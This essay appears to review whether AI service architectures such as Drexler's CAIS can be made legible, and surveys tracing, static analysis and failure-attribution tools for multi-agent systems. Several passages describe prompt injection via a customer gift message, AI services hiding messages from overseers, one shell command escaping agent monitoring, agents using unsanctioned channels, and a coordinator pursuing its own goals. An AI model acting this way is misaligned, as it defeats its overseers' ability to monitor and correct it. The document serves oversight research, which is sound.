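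Short lists of permitted calls limit direct calls much better than they limit indirect influence. If each of Monzo's 1,500 services could call six others and no paths overlapped, an intruder could get from one service to all the rest in four steps, but only by making each service along the way do something harmful. GitHub describes a harmless version of this problem, in which a repair script calls an internal service that downloads a file from GitHub. A filter on the script alone would not detect the download.

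The layered model limits such chains better, because if no service may call a higher layer, no sequence of calls can reach one either. Uber's extensions complicate this by letting a general platform run logic that belongs to a particular product. If a product team registers a driver check that makes a remote call from inside the platform, a call from a lower layer to a higher one could be part of the design.

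Gateways shorten the list by hiding detail. If the shop put Payments, Fraud and Ledger behind one gateway, Web and Checkout would each need only one permission. The list would no longer show which caller could cause a fraud check, and an engineer would have to get that from traces or the gateway's code.

When Checkout reaches Email through a queue, the link between them doesn't appear in a list of allowed calls or in a network record. The shop could restrict who may write to and read from each topic. If every topic had its own permissions, this would limit the possible edges to pairs in which one service may write to a topic and the other may read from it.

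## The claim that systems built from AI services are legible by design

Monzo had already split its software into services, but it had to enforce a list of the calls between them to make that list dependable. This bears on a proposal to build powerful AI systems from many bounded services instead of as one general agent, a program that pursues goals by choosing its own actions. Part of the proposal's appeal is the hope that such a system would be legible by design, meaning that overseers could see from its structure alone what its parts do and how they combine.

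*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest account of the proposal. Eric Drexler, an engineer, wrote it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and circulated it in pieces from late 2016. He argues mainly against the common picture of superintelligent AI as a single agent that rewrites itself in pursuit of its goals. Legibility is a secondary theme, and his claims about it are more careful than "legible by design" suggests.

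### What Drexler claimed

For Drexler, an AI service performs a task for a client, which can be a person or another program. His standard example is a translation service, which receives one text and returns another. Translating well may take extensive knowledge of the world, but it doesn't require making plans about the world. Larger services would use smaller ones, and some would specialize in coordinating the rest. Others would develop new services on request, so the collection could eventually cover any task people want done.

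He takes this structure from software engineering. He says that splitting large functions into smaller ones has been essential to making software comprehensible, and that modern software services are a model for how complex services of this kind develop. Since he chose the comparison, it is fair to test it on microservices.

Drexler does not expect people to understand how each service works internally. Neural networks store what they have learned as numbers that people often cannot interpret, and he thinks it would be unwise to assume that this will change. He claims that "component-level opacity is compatible with effective system-level transparency", which means that a system with opaque components can be transparent but need not be. He also writes that modular architectures make systems more understandable and predictable, but he is comparing them with undivided systems, so a modular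 system could still be hard to understand.

He describes several ways to see or limit what a system of opaque parts is doing. A service cannot pass on information that it never received, in training or in use. It may infer some of what it was not given, but inference has limits, since nobody could deduce an encyclopedia article from physics alone. Developers can also provide an ability through a separate tool. For example, if they train a delivery planner with access to a fast route calculator, pressure to save computation should make the planner less likely to learn to calculate routes itself, and its calls to the calculator will be visible. Finally, the services that a system calls can reveal what it is working on. A system that organizes food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food, so a call to one that helps synthesize neurotoxins might trigger a warning.

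Drexler does not claim that any of these measures is necessary or sufficient. He warns that some combinations of stable parts could behave in unexpected ways, and that linked services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He calls for further study of how to avoid this.

His later writing has a similar tone. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues for "open agencies" in place of opaque, unitary agents. In an open agency, people guide AI systems that plan and carry out consequential tasks. He writes that this approach can help tame many classic safety problems. His article on "role architectures" adapts the idea to language models. Because one general model can play many roles, he proposes building systems from models in diverse roles and argues that such systems can be practical, safe and effective.

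Bounded parts don't always come with a structure that people can follow. In iterated distillation and amplification, another proposal for safe AI, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for copies of an AI to answer, and developers then train a new AI to imitate the whole process. As Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, points out, this allows several layers of division that people cannot comprehend, as long as the smallest pieces are tasks that people can do. (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services, Drexler's name for his model.)

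### Three premises

Drexler does not present a formal argument for legibility. The stronger claim, that structure alone is enough, needs three premises:

1. Each part has a known task and a known interface.
2. The operator knows which parts call which.
3. An overseer can work out how the whole behaves from the first two.

For a system to be legible by design, dividing it into services would have to make all three premises true without further work. The definition of a service supports the first, because a service exists to perform a task. Drexler writes that developers "can, if we choose, also shape and monitor information flows among opaque components", so the second depends on what developers choose to do. His information limits and patterns of use give some support to the third.

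### How microservices fare

Microservices roughly meet the first premise, because each has endpoints and a team built it for a purpose. By default they don't meet the second. It holds only where someone has enforced it, as with direct calls between Monzo's services.

The third premise is harder to test because so few companies meet the second. Suppose the shop's engineers have a perfect graph, and that Web, Checkout and Payments each try a failing call up to three times. The rule is sensible for each team. But if Ledger becomes so slow that every call to it fails, one order can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to Ledger. Engineers who knew all three retry rules could easily predict this, but neither the graph nor the list of endpoints includes those rules.

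So the premise can fail merely because the description of each part is incomplete, and the shop can fix that by writing the rule down. This is harder if the parts are neural networks, because a network may have learned when to retry, leaving no rule to copy into its description.

Reasoning about information works better. Let K(u) be the information that service u holds at the start. Calls carry information both ways, as requests and answers, so the most that service v can end up with is

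everything v can infer from ⋃ K(u), over v itself and every u that a chain of edges connects to v

Suppose Fraud holds a risk score for each customer, and the shop wants to be sure that Email can never receive the scores. A score could reach Email if Fraud returned it to Payments, Payments passed it to Checkout, and Checkout sent it to Email in a message. A map without the rare edge from Payments to Fraud would show Fraud as isolated, so the scores would look safe.

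A false edge such as Checkout → Tax would only make the engineers too cautious, but one missing edge can make the guarantee worthless. Using Drexler's information limit in this way therefore requires a recall of 1. Static analysis, traces and flow logs did not reach that recall for the shop, even combined.

### Where AI services could do better

Experience with microservices may be too pessimistic a guide to AI services. Gluck did not list oversight by outsiders among Uber's reasons for adopting microservices. A company that designed AI services for oversight could give every service an identity, record all calls and reject undeclared ones from the start. Google's experience with Dapper suggests that this takes little work when nearly all programs use the same libraries. One developer's AI services could be that uniform, but services from competing companies probably would not be.

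Companies that started mapping their services late have still recovered much of their dependency graphs, and the gaps are mostly of known kinds, such as rare calls and messages sent through queues. A designer who knows this could avoid queues that drop the request's context or deliberately test rarely used calls.

Drexler compares AI services with a single large agent, and here the analogy with software supports his claim. A monolith's connections are at least present in its source code, where an analyser can look for them, and moving to microservices hid some of them behind network addresses and message queues. A neural network computes its answers by arithmetic on a very large set of numbers, with no named functions calling one another for an analyser to find. Drexler argues that a black box performing a complex task has to reproduce the task's structure internally, but in an opaque form.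 Dividing the work among services would move some of that structure to places where engineers can record it. AI developers might therefore gain legibility by splitting up their systems, even though software companies lost some by doing so.

Services improve legibility less when the single agent they replace uses outside tools, such as a search engine or a database, because engineers can record those calls too. The agent's planning stays hidden, but so does the planning inside each AI service. Services help more when more of the planning happens between them. Drexler saw little practical reason to build general agents. According to a summary of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, his recent work does not fully explore when people might still want them.

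### Callers that choose at run time

A microservice's programmers usually decide which services it will call. An AI service could make that decision itself, and Drexler describes how. Developers would represent both tasks and services as vectors, which are lists of numbers, arranged so that a task lies close to the services suited to it. A caller describes its task as a vector q, and the system finds the service whose vector k is closest. A common measure is cosine similarity:

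similarity(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

Real vectors would have tens to thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect on the graph. Suppose the shop rebuilds Payments this way, and another team later registers a new service called Audit.

| Request from Payments | Fraud (1, 0) | Ledger (0, 1) | Audit (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

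Before Audit exists, the first request goes to Fraud and the second to Ledger, although the two requests may differ only in wording. Once Audit is available, both go to Audit. Payments loses its edges to Fraud and Ledger and gains one to Audit, without any change to its code. A check like Uber's, which tests a service's dependencies whenever its team releases a new version, would not run.

Static analysis of Payments would find only a call to the matching system. In the original shop, one edge in five depended on an address looked up at runtime, and here every edge from an AI caller would. Payments can call only registered services, so the registry limits the possible edges. But if 1,000 services may all call one another, that limit is 999,000 edges, which is of little use to an overseer. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 close matches among more than 10 million vectors in milliseconds,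 so the registry could be far larger. It could also grow during use, since some of his services would develop others on demand.

Supporters of the proposal can reasonably reply that the matching system is an excellent place to keep a record. If every choice passes through it, it can log the caller, the request and the chosen service, without sampling or tracing code in each service. Few companies have such a complete record of their microservices. However, it would contain only observed edges and miss any call between services that already had each other's addresses. Drexler's scheme also allows developers to fix the matches for critical services in advance. A permission list like Monzo's would then work, but those services would lose the flexibility that made run-time matching attractive.

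### Requests in ordinary language

Ledger might offer two operations, reading a balance and recording a payment, and return an error for anything else. A service built on a language model can accept any request in plain words. Its operator knows the service's intended task, but not which other tasks it will perform if a caller asks. This weakens the first premise, which microservices come closest to meeting.

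Suppose a language model that writes and sends messages replaces the Email service. Checkout can request an order confirmation or a summary of the customer's past complaints through the same edge, so a rule that permits Checkout → Email permits both. The model also receives data and instructions mixed together in ordinary language. If a customer types a command into the gift message box, Checkout may pass it on with the order and the model may follow it, which is called prompt injection. The service dependency graph would show only a normal call from Checkout, even though the instruction came from the customer.

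General language models also weaken one of Drexler's limits. He expected a service to reliably lack abilities far from its task, so that a vision system, for example, could not prove theorems. That is reasonable for a network trained on one task, but a single language model can translate, write code and plan. In a role architecture, the boundary between two parts may be little more than different instructions to the same model. His limit on private information still holds, since a model that never received the shop's customer list cannot leak it. His translation example also partly holds, because a service that handles one text and then stops is bounded regardless of how much it knows.

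Plain language helps overseers because they can read it. A flow log shows that Checkout contacted Email, but a logged request in words may also show why. Developers who want a fixed interface can still make the model accept only certain fields and a short list of operations. Email would then be about as predictable to its callers as Ledger is, and the remaining uncertainty would be inside the service.

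Readable requests help only if they mean what they seem to mean. Two AI services could hide messages to each other in harmless-looking text, which ordinary microservices have no reason to do. In an online discussion, Drexler responded to concerns about such cooperation by saying that even among people, large conspiracies are harder to sustain because some members defect. He argued that deliberate diversity among AI systems can almost guarantee that they won't align with one another. But somebody has to arrange that diversity, and copies of one model in different roles may provide little of it.

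### Whether developers would keep the parts understandable

Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler several times before writing his critique, and he agrees with some of them. He finds it plausible that AI services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that surpasses people at nearly everything. He also thinks a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent. His main objection is that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to ensure it is safe, while the weaker the services are, the harder it is to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent.

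Ngo's point about interfaces matters more for legibility. He accepts that advanced AI may have modules, but argues that requiring people to specify, or even understand, the modules' roles and interfaces would make a system very uncompetitive with one that learned them freely. As evidence he cites end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on its final results without prescribing the intermediate steps. By 2019 it was already beating other methods on relatively simple tasks.

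He offers his own essay as an example of work that is hard to divide among services. While writing, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, update it often and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He adds that the model depends on each service having a specific, known task. Otherwise, each lobe of the human brain could count as a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

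Drexler uses a translation system from 2017 to show that dividing labour is efficient even for a task that looks indivisible. A managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands, and during training these "experts" came to specialize in what Drexler calls peculiar aspects of the text. The example is good evidence for his point about efficiency, but it also counts against the first premise, because nobody had assigned the experts their specialities. An operator could record every call from the manager, which would fully satisfy the second premise, and the first would still be false.

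Drexler answers the argument from competition by saying that separate, well-trained parts often perform better. A self-driving car trained only on roads may rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, but a component that models human behaviour in many settings could have learned about it from playgrounds. Developers can also test such a component by itself and reuse it elsewhere. If he is right, developers have commercial reasons to build identifiable parts, and they give up little to make systems legible.

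The disagreement depends on how much performance a system loses when people must be able to understand its interfaces, and neither writer measured this. The development of language models has since supported Ngo on one point, because a single model now provides many services that might once have needed separate systems. It is weaker evidence about interfaces, since developers can still give a general model a narrow role and a fixed output format.

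### The service that coordinates the others

Something has to combine the services for each new task. Ngo argues that an overseer service doing this would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to run for a long time to carry out complex plans. If it is goal-oriented, it could use the other services to pursue its own goals. He guesses that Drexler would propose building the overseer from bounded services, which again raises the question of whether such a system could compete.

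An overseer of this kind would make the second premise easy to satisfy but almost useless. If it calls 50 services that call nothing else, the graph is a star with 50 edges, and a short log might contain them all. But there are 50^10, or about 10^17, possible sequences of ten calls. A harmless plan and a harmful one could use the same edges and differ only inside one opaque node.

Drexler's idea of watching which services a system uses would help if a harmful plan needed an unusual service, as in his neurotoxin example. It would not help much against a fraudulent payment, which uses Ledger the same way an honest payment does. Rare harm is also hard to detect without many false alarms. Suppose 10 plans in a million are harmful, and a monitor flags all 10 along with 1% of the others. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one warning in 1,000 would be real.

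He also proposes that independent AI services criticize proposals and test them adversarially, much as engineering teams review one another's designs. These critics could examine the overseer's plan, which the graph leaves out, if the overseer has to disclose it before acting.

People may not stay involved long enough to use any of this. Ngo expects them to be removed for the sake of efficiency, because a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's advice no longer has a role. Separate services might then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value, a danger that Ngo says Drexler also recognizes. Drexler still expects senior decision-makers to keep control of strategy, because the stakes are high, speed matters less and people can evaluate advice before acting on it. That argument covers only the few decisions that reach an executive, not the many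 small choices about which service to call next, which nobody would have time to approve individually.

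## What can be recorded of calls between AI agents today

Companies now run enough AI agents that some of these questions can be studied directly instead of by analogy. The AI developer Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its most-used internal platform. The figure seems to count running copies, so it is more comparable to Meta's 12 million service instances than to its 18,500 services. It doesn't show how many kinds of agent there were or which of them communicated. A graph with a node for every copy could have up to about 900 million edges, and it could be out of date within minutes because an agent may exist for only one task. A usable map would have to group agents by role.

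### How agents call tools and one another

An agent combines a language model with an ordinary program. The model can't contact anything by itself, so it writes a request for a tool, and the program sends the request and gives the model the answer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for this exchange. A server offers a list of tools, the model picks one, and the agent's program sends a message with the tool's name and arguments. In an example published with the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), an application called "my-app" calls a tool named "search" to look for otters.

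According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, that revision requires every call over the web to carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can log which tool an agent used without opening the message. Netflix's flow logs lacked this kind of detail. The rule doesn't cover tools that run as programs on the agent's own machine.

The protocol also recommends, but does not require, that callers identify themselves on each request, and callers supply their own names. If a shop ran five agents inside one application, all five might appear as "my-app". The revision also removed sessions, which had given each client's series of calls a shared identifier. A server that needs to keep state between calls now returns a label, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Anyone who used the session identifier to group an agent's calls now needs another way to group them.

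Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* describes a standard in which one agent gives another a task and receives the result, called an artifact. The agents can also exchange messages along the way. The A2A specification is meant for "independent, potentially opaque" agents, which can work together without access to each other's internals. This resembles Drexler's arrangement of opaque parts and visible connections. An observer can record the task and the artifact but not how the second agent produced the artifact.

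### What a trace of an agent contains

OpenTelemetry, the tracing standard, defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions "Development", and they have changed often. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.39 added MCP calls and version 1.41 added workflows.

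The monitoring company Honeycomb advises that the calling agent record the invocation and the called agent record its own work under its own name. The graph can then include the edge between them even if the called agent records nothing, provided the caller names it. However, documentation from Axiom, another vendor, lists the agent's name and ID as required only "when available". Honeycomb displays an agent without a name as "Unknown", a label that Netflix's engineers also repeatedly asked about.

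Older conventions are still in use, and a proposal from a Kubernetes working group recommends translating them into OpenTelemetry's terms. A company whose teams chose different tools has to do this before it can merge their traces.

Suppose the shop adds a Support agent that handles complaints. Support uses A2A to ask a Refund agent for a decision. Refund uses MCP to read the order from Ledger, then runs a command on its own machine that contacts Email. The true graph of this work has three edges: Support → Refund, Refund → Ledger and Refund → Email. Recovering the first two from a trace depends on whether both the A2A and MCP calls pass on the request's identifier.

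MCP has had an agreed place for that identifier since it adopted a rule reserving three keys in each message. Model Context Protocol explains that if developers chose different names for the keys, traces would break. The rule settles the names but doesn't oblige anyone to send them. Support in the software varies:

- The official MCP library for Ruby passes the keys through untouched, but Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* leaves it to developers to connect them to a tracing system.
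- Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, could at first join a server's spans to the caller's trace only when both ran in the same process. It did this by modifying private parts of the MCP library for Python. Version 2 of that library passes the context by itself.
- The agent framework AG2 sends the standard tracing header with each A2A call. Without it, AG2's *Tracing Remote Agents* warns, engineers have to match the logs of each service by hand.

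Aion's A2A tracing extension specifies that the caller sends trace context to the called agent, which should not return it in its response. Both sides therefore need to send their spans to the same store. Teams in one company can arrange this easily, but two companies may not want to.

With good libraries, context can survive these handoffs for the same reason it survived at Google. The program around the model attaches the identifier, whatever the model decides to do. Designs that rely on the model are weaker. For example, *Graph of Trace* (2026), a system for following scientific agents, depends on the agent calling its tracing tools at the right moments, and the paper acknowledges that the graph becomes incomplete if the agent skips them.

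Even an unbroken trace may not show who asked for the work. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that traces and delegations form different graphs. If Refund waits until the next day for a manager's approval, one delegation from Support may produce two traces. If Refund handles three complaints together, one trace may contain work for three delegations. AOS therefore proposes a separate delegation ID, which would also represent the batched work that Dapper's spans could not.

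Public traces of AI agents often contain too little information to rebuild any dependency graph. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compares formats for traces that engineers can replay to test the machines serving AI models. The SWE-smith format includes messages and tool calls, but not the dependencies between requests or the hierarchy of agents. The Mooncake format omits all four of these and mainly records the amount of text, timings and signs of reuse.

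Where the data is richer, programs can infer links between calls. *AgentTrails* (2026) connects two tool calls when the later one explicitly mentions something the earlier one produced. This should yield few false links, but it would miss cases where the model rephrased a result before using it. According to the paper, checking such graphs requires benchmarks with known dependencies.

### Commands and channels outside the trace

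The shop's trace would contain Refund's command but not the command's connection to Email. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentSight* that a single shell command is enough to escape monitoring built into an agent's program. Their tool instead uses eBPF to read the agent's conversation with the model before encryption and to record the processes, files and connections on the machine.

AgentSight links the two streams in three ways. It tracks which process started which, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's answer, and matches file names or addresses in the answer with those in the actions. On three programming tasks, each run three times, it slowed the agent by 2.9% on average. Zheng and colleagues also watched six Claude Code agents develop software together. Some of them delayed one another by locking the same files. This involves no call, so it would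 not appear as an edge in a map of calls.

These case studies show that the tool can reveal useful things, but they don't measure how often its links are right. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, treat that as the main difficulty, because blaming agent A for something agent B did can be worse than admitting ignorance. Their rule for linking a command s to a process is strict. If K(s) is the set of processes seen within a few seconds that fit the command, then

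link(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and no link otherwise

If Refund and Support both run a Python script at the same time, and both processes fit, ExecWeave draws no link. But its basic version takes snapshots of the machine at intervals and can miss a short-lived process. If it misses Refund's script and records Support's, only one candidate remains, and the rule links Refund's command to Support's process. Wong and Chen reproduced this error in their tests. The snapshots also made the test programs take between 62% and 409% longer.

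Wong and Chen compared ten systems for observing agents, using documentation checked in September 2026. Only AgentSight and their own system had a documented, built-in way to watch the operating system independently. The other eight, including LangSmith and Langfuse, rely on what the agent's software reports. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes another tool that logs what an agent and its subprocesses do, so engineers can see the activity behind a step that the agent's own record shows as one tool call.

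METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages through an unsanctioned channel. A dependency graph built only from permitted protocol calls would omit such connections.

### Reading agents' code and taking inventory

Source code can at least show what an agent's developers connected it to. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built *AgentFlow*, a static analyser for agent programs. These programs express dependencies differently from ordinary software. For example, a developer may list an agent's tools and the other agents it may hand work to, and the framework turns those lists into possible calls. AgentFlow recognises 143 such constructs in five Python frameworks. Its graph includes every call the program permits, because the code doesn't show which ones the model will choose.

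On 60 projects, AgentFlow found 738 agents and 639 possible transfers of control. One earlier tool found 284 agents and 185 transfers. Another found 149 agents and 352 transfers, but it failed on 29 projects. These counts don't show whether AgentFlow is more accurate.

AgentFlow searched 5,399 programs for paths by which outside text could influence a powerful tool. In a separate audit of its accuracy, Wang and colleagues inspected 100 of its reports and confirmed 73 as real risks. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow had classified it, for example because it could only read data. So 98 of the 100 reported paths were genuine. Among 100 agents with powerful tools that AgentFlow had not reported, it had missed nine risks, partly because static analysis can miss tools that programs attach while running, just as it misses Payments → Ledger.

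AgentFlow doesn't cover finished products such as Claude Code. It would probably detect that Refund can run commands, but not that one of those commands contacts Email. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) presents another security analyser for agent programs, along with a collection of 67 code repositories.

The same analysis can produce an inventory of agents, which Wang and colleagues compared with the output of existing tools on 100 projects. Trusera's tool listed 3,615 items but no agents, because it catalogued models, software packages and similar parts. Cisco's listed 141 items and 22 links between them. AgentFlow listed 2,295 items and 1,008 links. A company could therefore get a long list from an inventory tool and still not know which tools each agent can use.

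There is less research on what organisations know about the agents they run. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent products. It starts from the observation that basic questions lack clear answers, such as who develops the most influential agents and in which fields people use them. It covers products on the market, so it doesn't measure whether a company can list the agents its staff run or the systems those agents reach. Researchers could survey companies for such lists and compare them with the companies' network records.

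### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Even if engineers can record every call, they still have to work out what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tests how well language models do this. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and people designed the other, the five-agent Magentic-One, by hand.

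Who&When defines a decisive error as a step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted accordingly. The step is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

When several steps qualify as the cause of a failure, the earliest one counts. Three experts identified this step by reading the logs. They spent 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

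The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. Accuracy was this low even though the records were good by the standards of microservices. The agents took turns, and the log contained every edge and the full text of every message.

Later results on the same benchmark are mixed. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, given the whole log at once, named the right agent in 59.77% of the Magentic-One failures but the right step in only 6.90%. With 5.7 agents per run on average, guessing would name the right agent in roughly a fifth of cases. *DeFA* (2026) tested a method that reads the log one step at a time. Across three configurations, the method found the exact step in 22–27% of all 184 failures and came within three steps in about 60%. An engineer could use its output to choose where to start reading the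 log, but not to settle which step caused the failure.

High scores can also come from the way researchers label failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) showed that always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their failures, which come from simulated customer service. They then checked the labels by replaying the runs and testing, after each change an agent made to the database, whether the correct actions could still produce the correct result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a step that made success impossible. In most of the rest, the agent gave up early, and by convention the label went to that point. They therefore propose subtracting the accuracy of the best rule that ignores the content. On other data, several published methods keep a clear advantage after this correction.

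The experts' labels are also uncertain because, as *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues, people who make different assumptions about the right way to do a task can reasonably disagree about which step caused a failure. The paper keeps several opinions instead of requiring one answer.

Who&When Pro avoids some of this by creating failures with a known cause. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failures from 15 agent frameworks, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses only the runs with several agents, because attribution is "nearly saturated" on runs with one. If that holds for ordinary failures, dividing work among agents makes errors harder to locate, but it may not hold, since an inserted error could stand out more than one an agent makes by itself.

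Engineers also have to notice a failure before they can trace it, and agents often fail without an error message. Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model whether each customer-service run had succeeded, and it labeled 99% of the runs failures. When they compared pairs of one failed and one successful run, the model gave the failed run a higher probability of failure in only 43% of pairs, no better than chance. A monitor that compared the agent's internal activity with that of successful runs ranked the failed run higher in 79% of pairs, but this fell to 62% for failures that left no visible sign. Such a monitor requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its models usually lacks.

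A 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues investigated why multi-agent systems fail. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises the study's first version, in which experts examined five open-source frameworks on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor design and specification, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. Clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to fix these failures. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the study's dataset later grew to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks and that a language model assigned the labels.

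Misalignment may not show up on a map of calls, like the mix-up of cents and euros between Payments and Ledger. Support might ask Refund to "sort out" an order, and Refund might cancel it. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all these failures, because the way a system is organised can cause them. They studied the models and frameworks of 2025, so the proportions may have changed since.

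### Methods that remain untested on agents

Researchers have applied static analysis, tracing and kernel observation to agents, but none of these studies scores its graph of agents against a complete, independently established list of edges. Wang and colleagues suggest a partial check, in which a static tool lists the possible paths and tests then try to exercise them.

So far, researchers have injected faults mainly to create failures for benchmarks. None of these studies blocks an agent in a working system to find out which others need it, as Uber did with its services. The experiment would be harder to interpret with agents, because a model that loses one tool may find another. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that uses general-purpose commands to get the effect of a version-control tool. The same edge could therefore be fail-open in one run and fail-close in the next. If agents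 fail 20% of tasks normally and 30% when a particular helper is missing, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold would require about 290 runs with the helper and 290 without.

Agent frameworks could lose trace context at the same kinds of queues as microservices do, but none of these studies tests Dang and colleagues' agent-run repair on traces of the agents themselves.

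Nobody has also published a count like Monzo's of the connections that enforced rules allow a company's agents to use. Some frameworks let developers require a person's approval before an agent uses a tool, and AgentFlow found 60 control policies, a category that includes these approval rules, in its 60 projects. A list of permitted tools would restrict Refund very little if one of those tools can run any command, because a command can contact anything the machine can reach.
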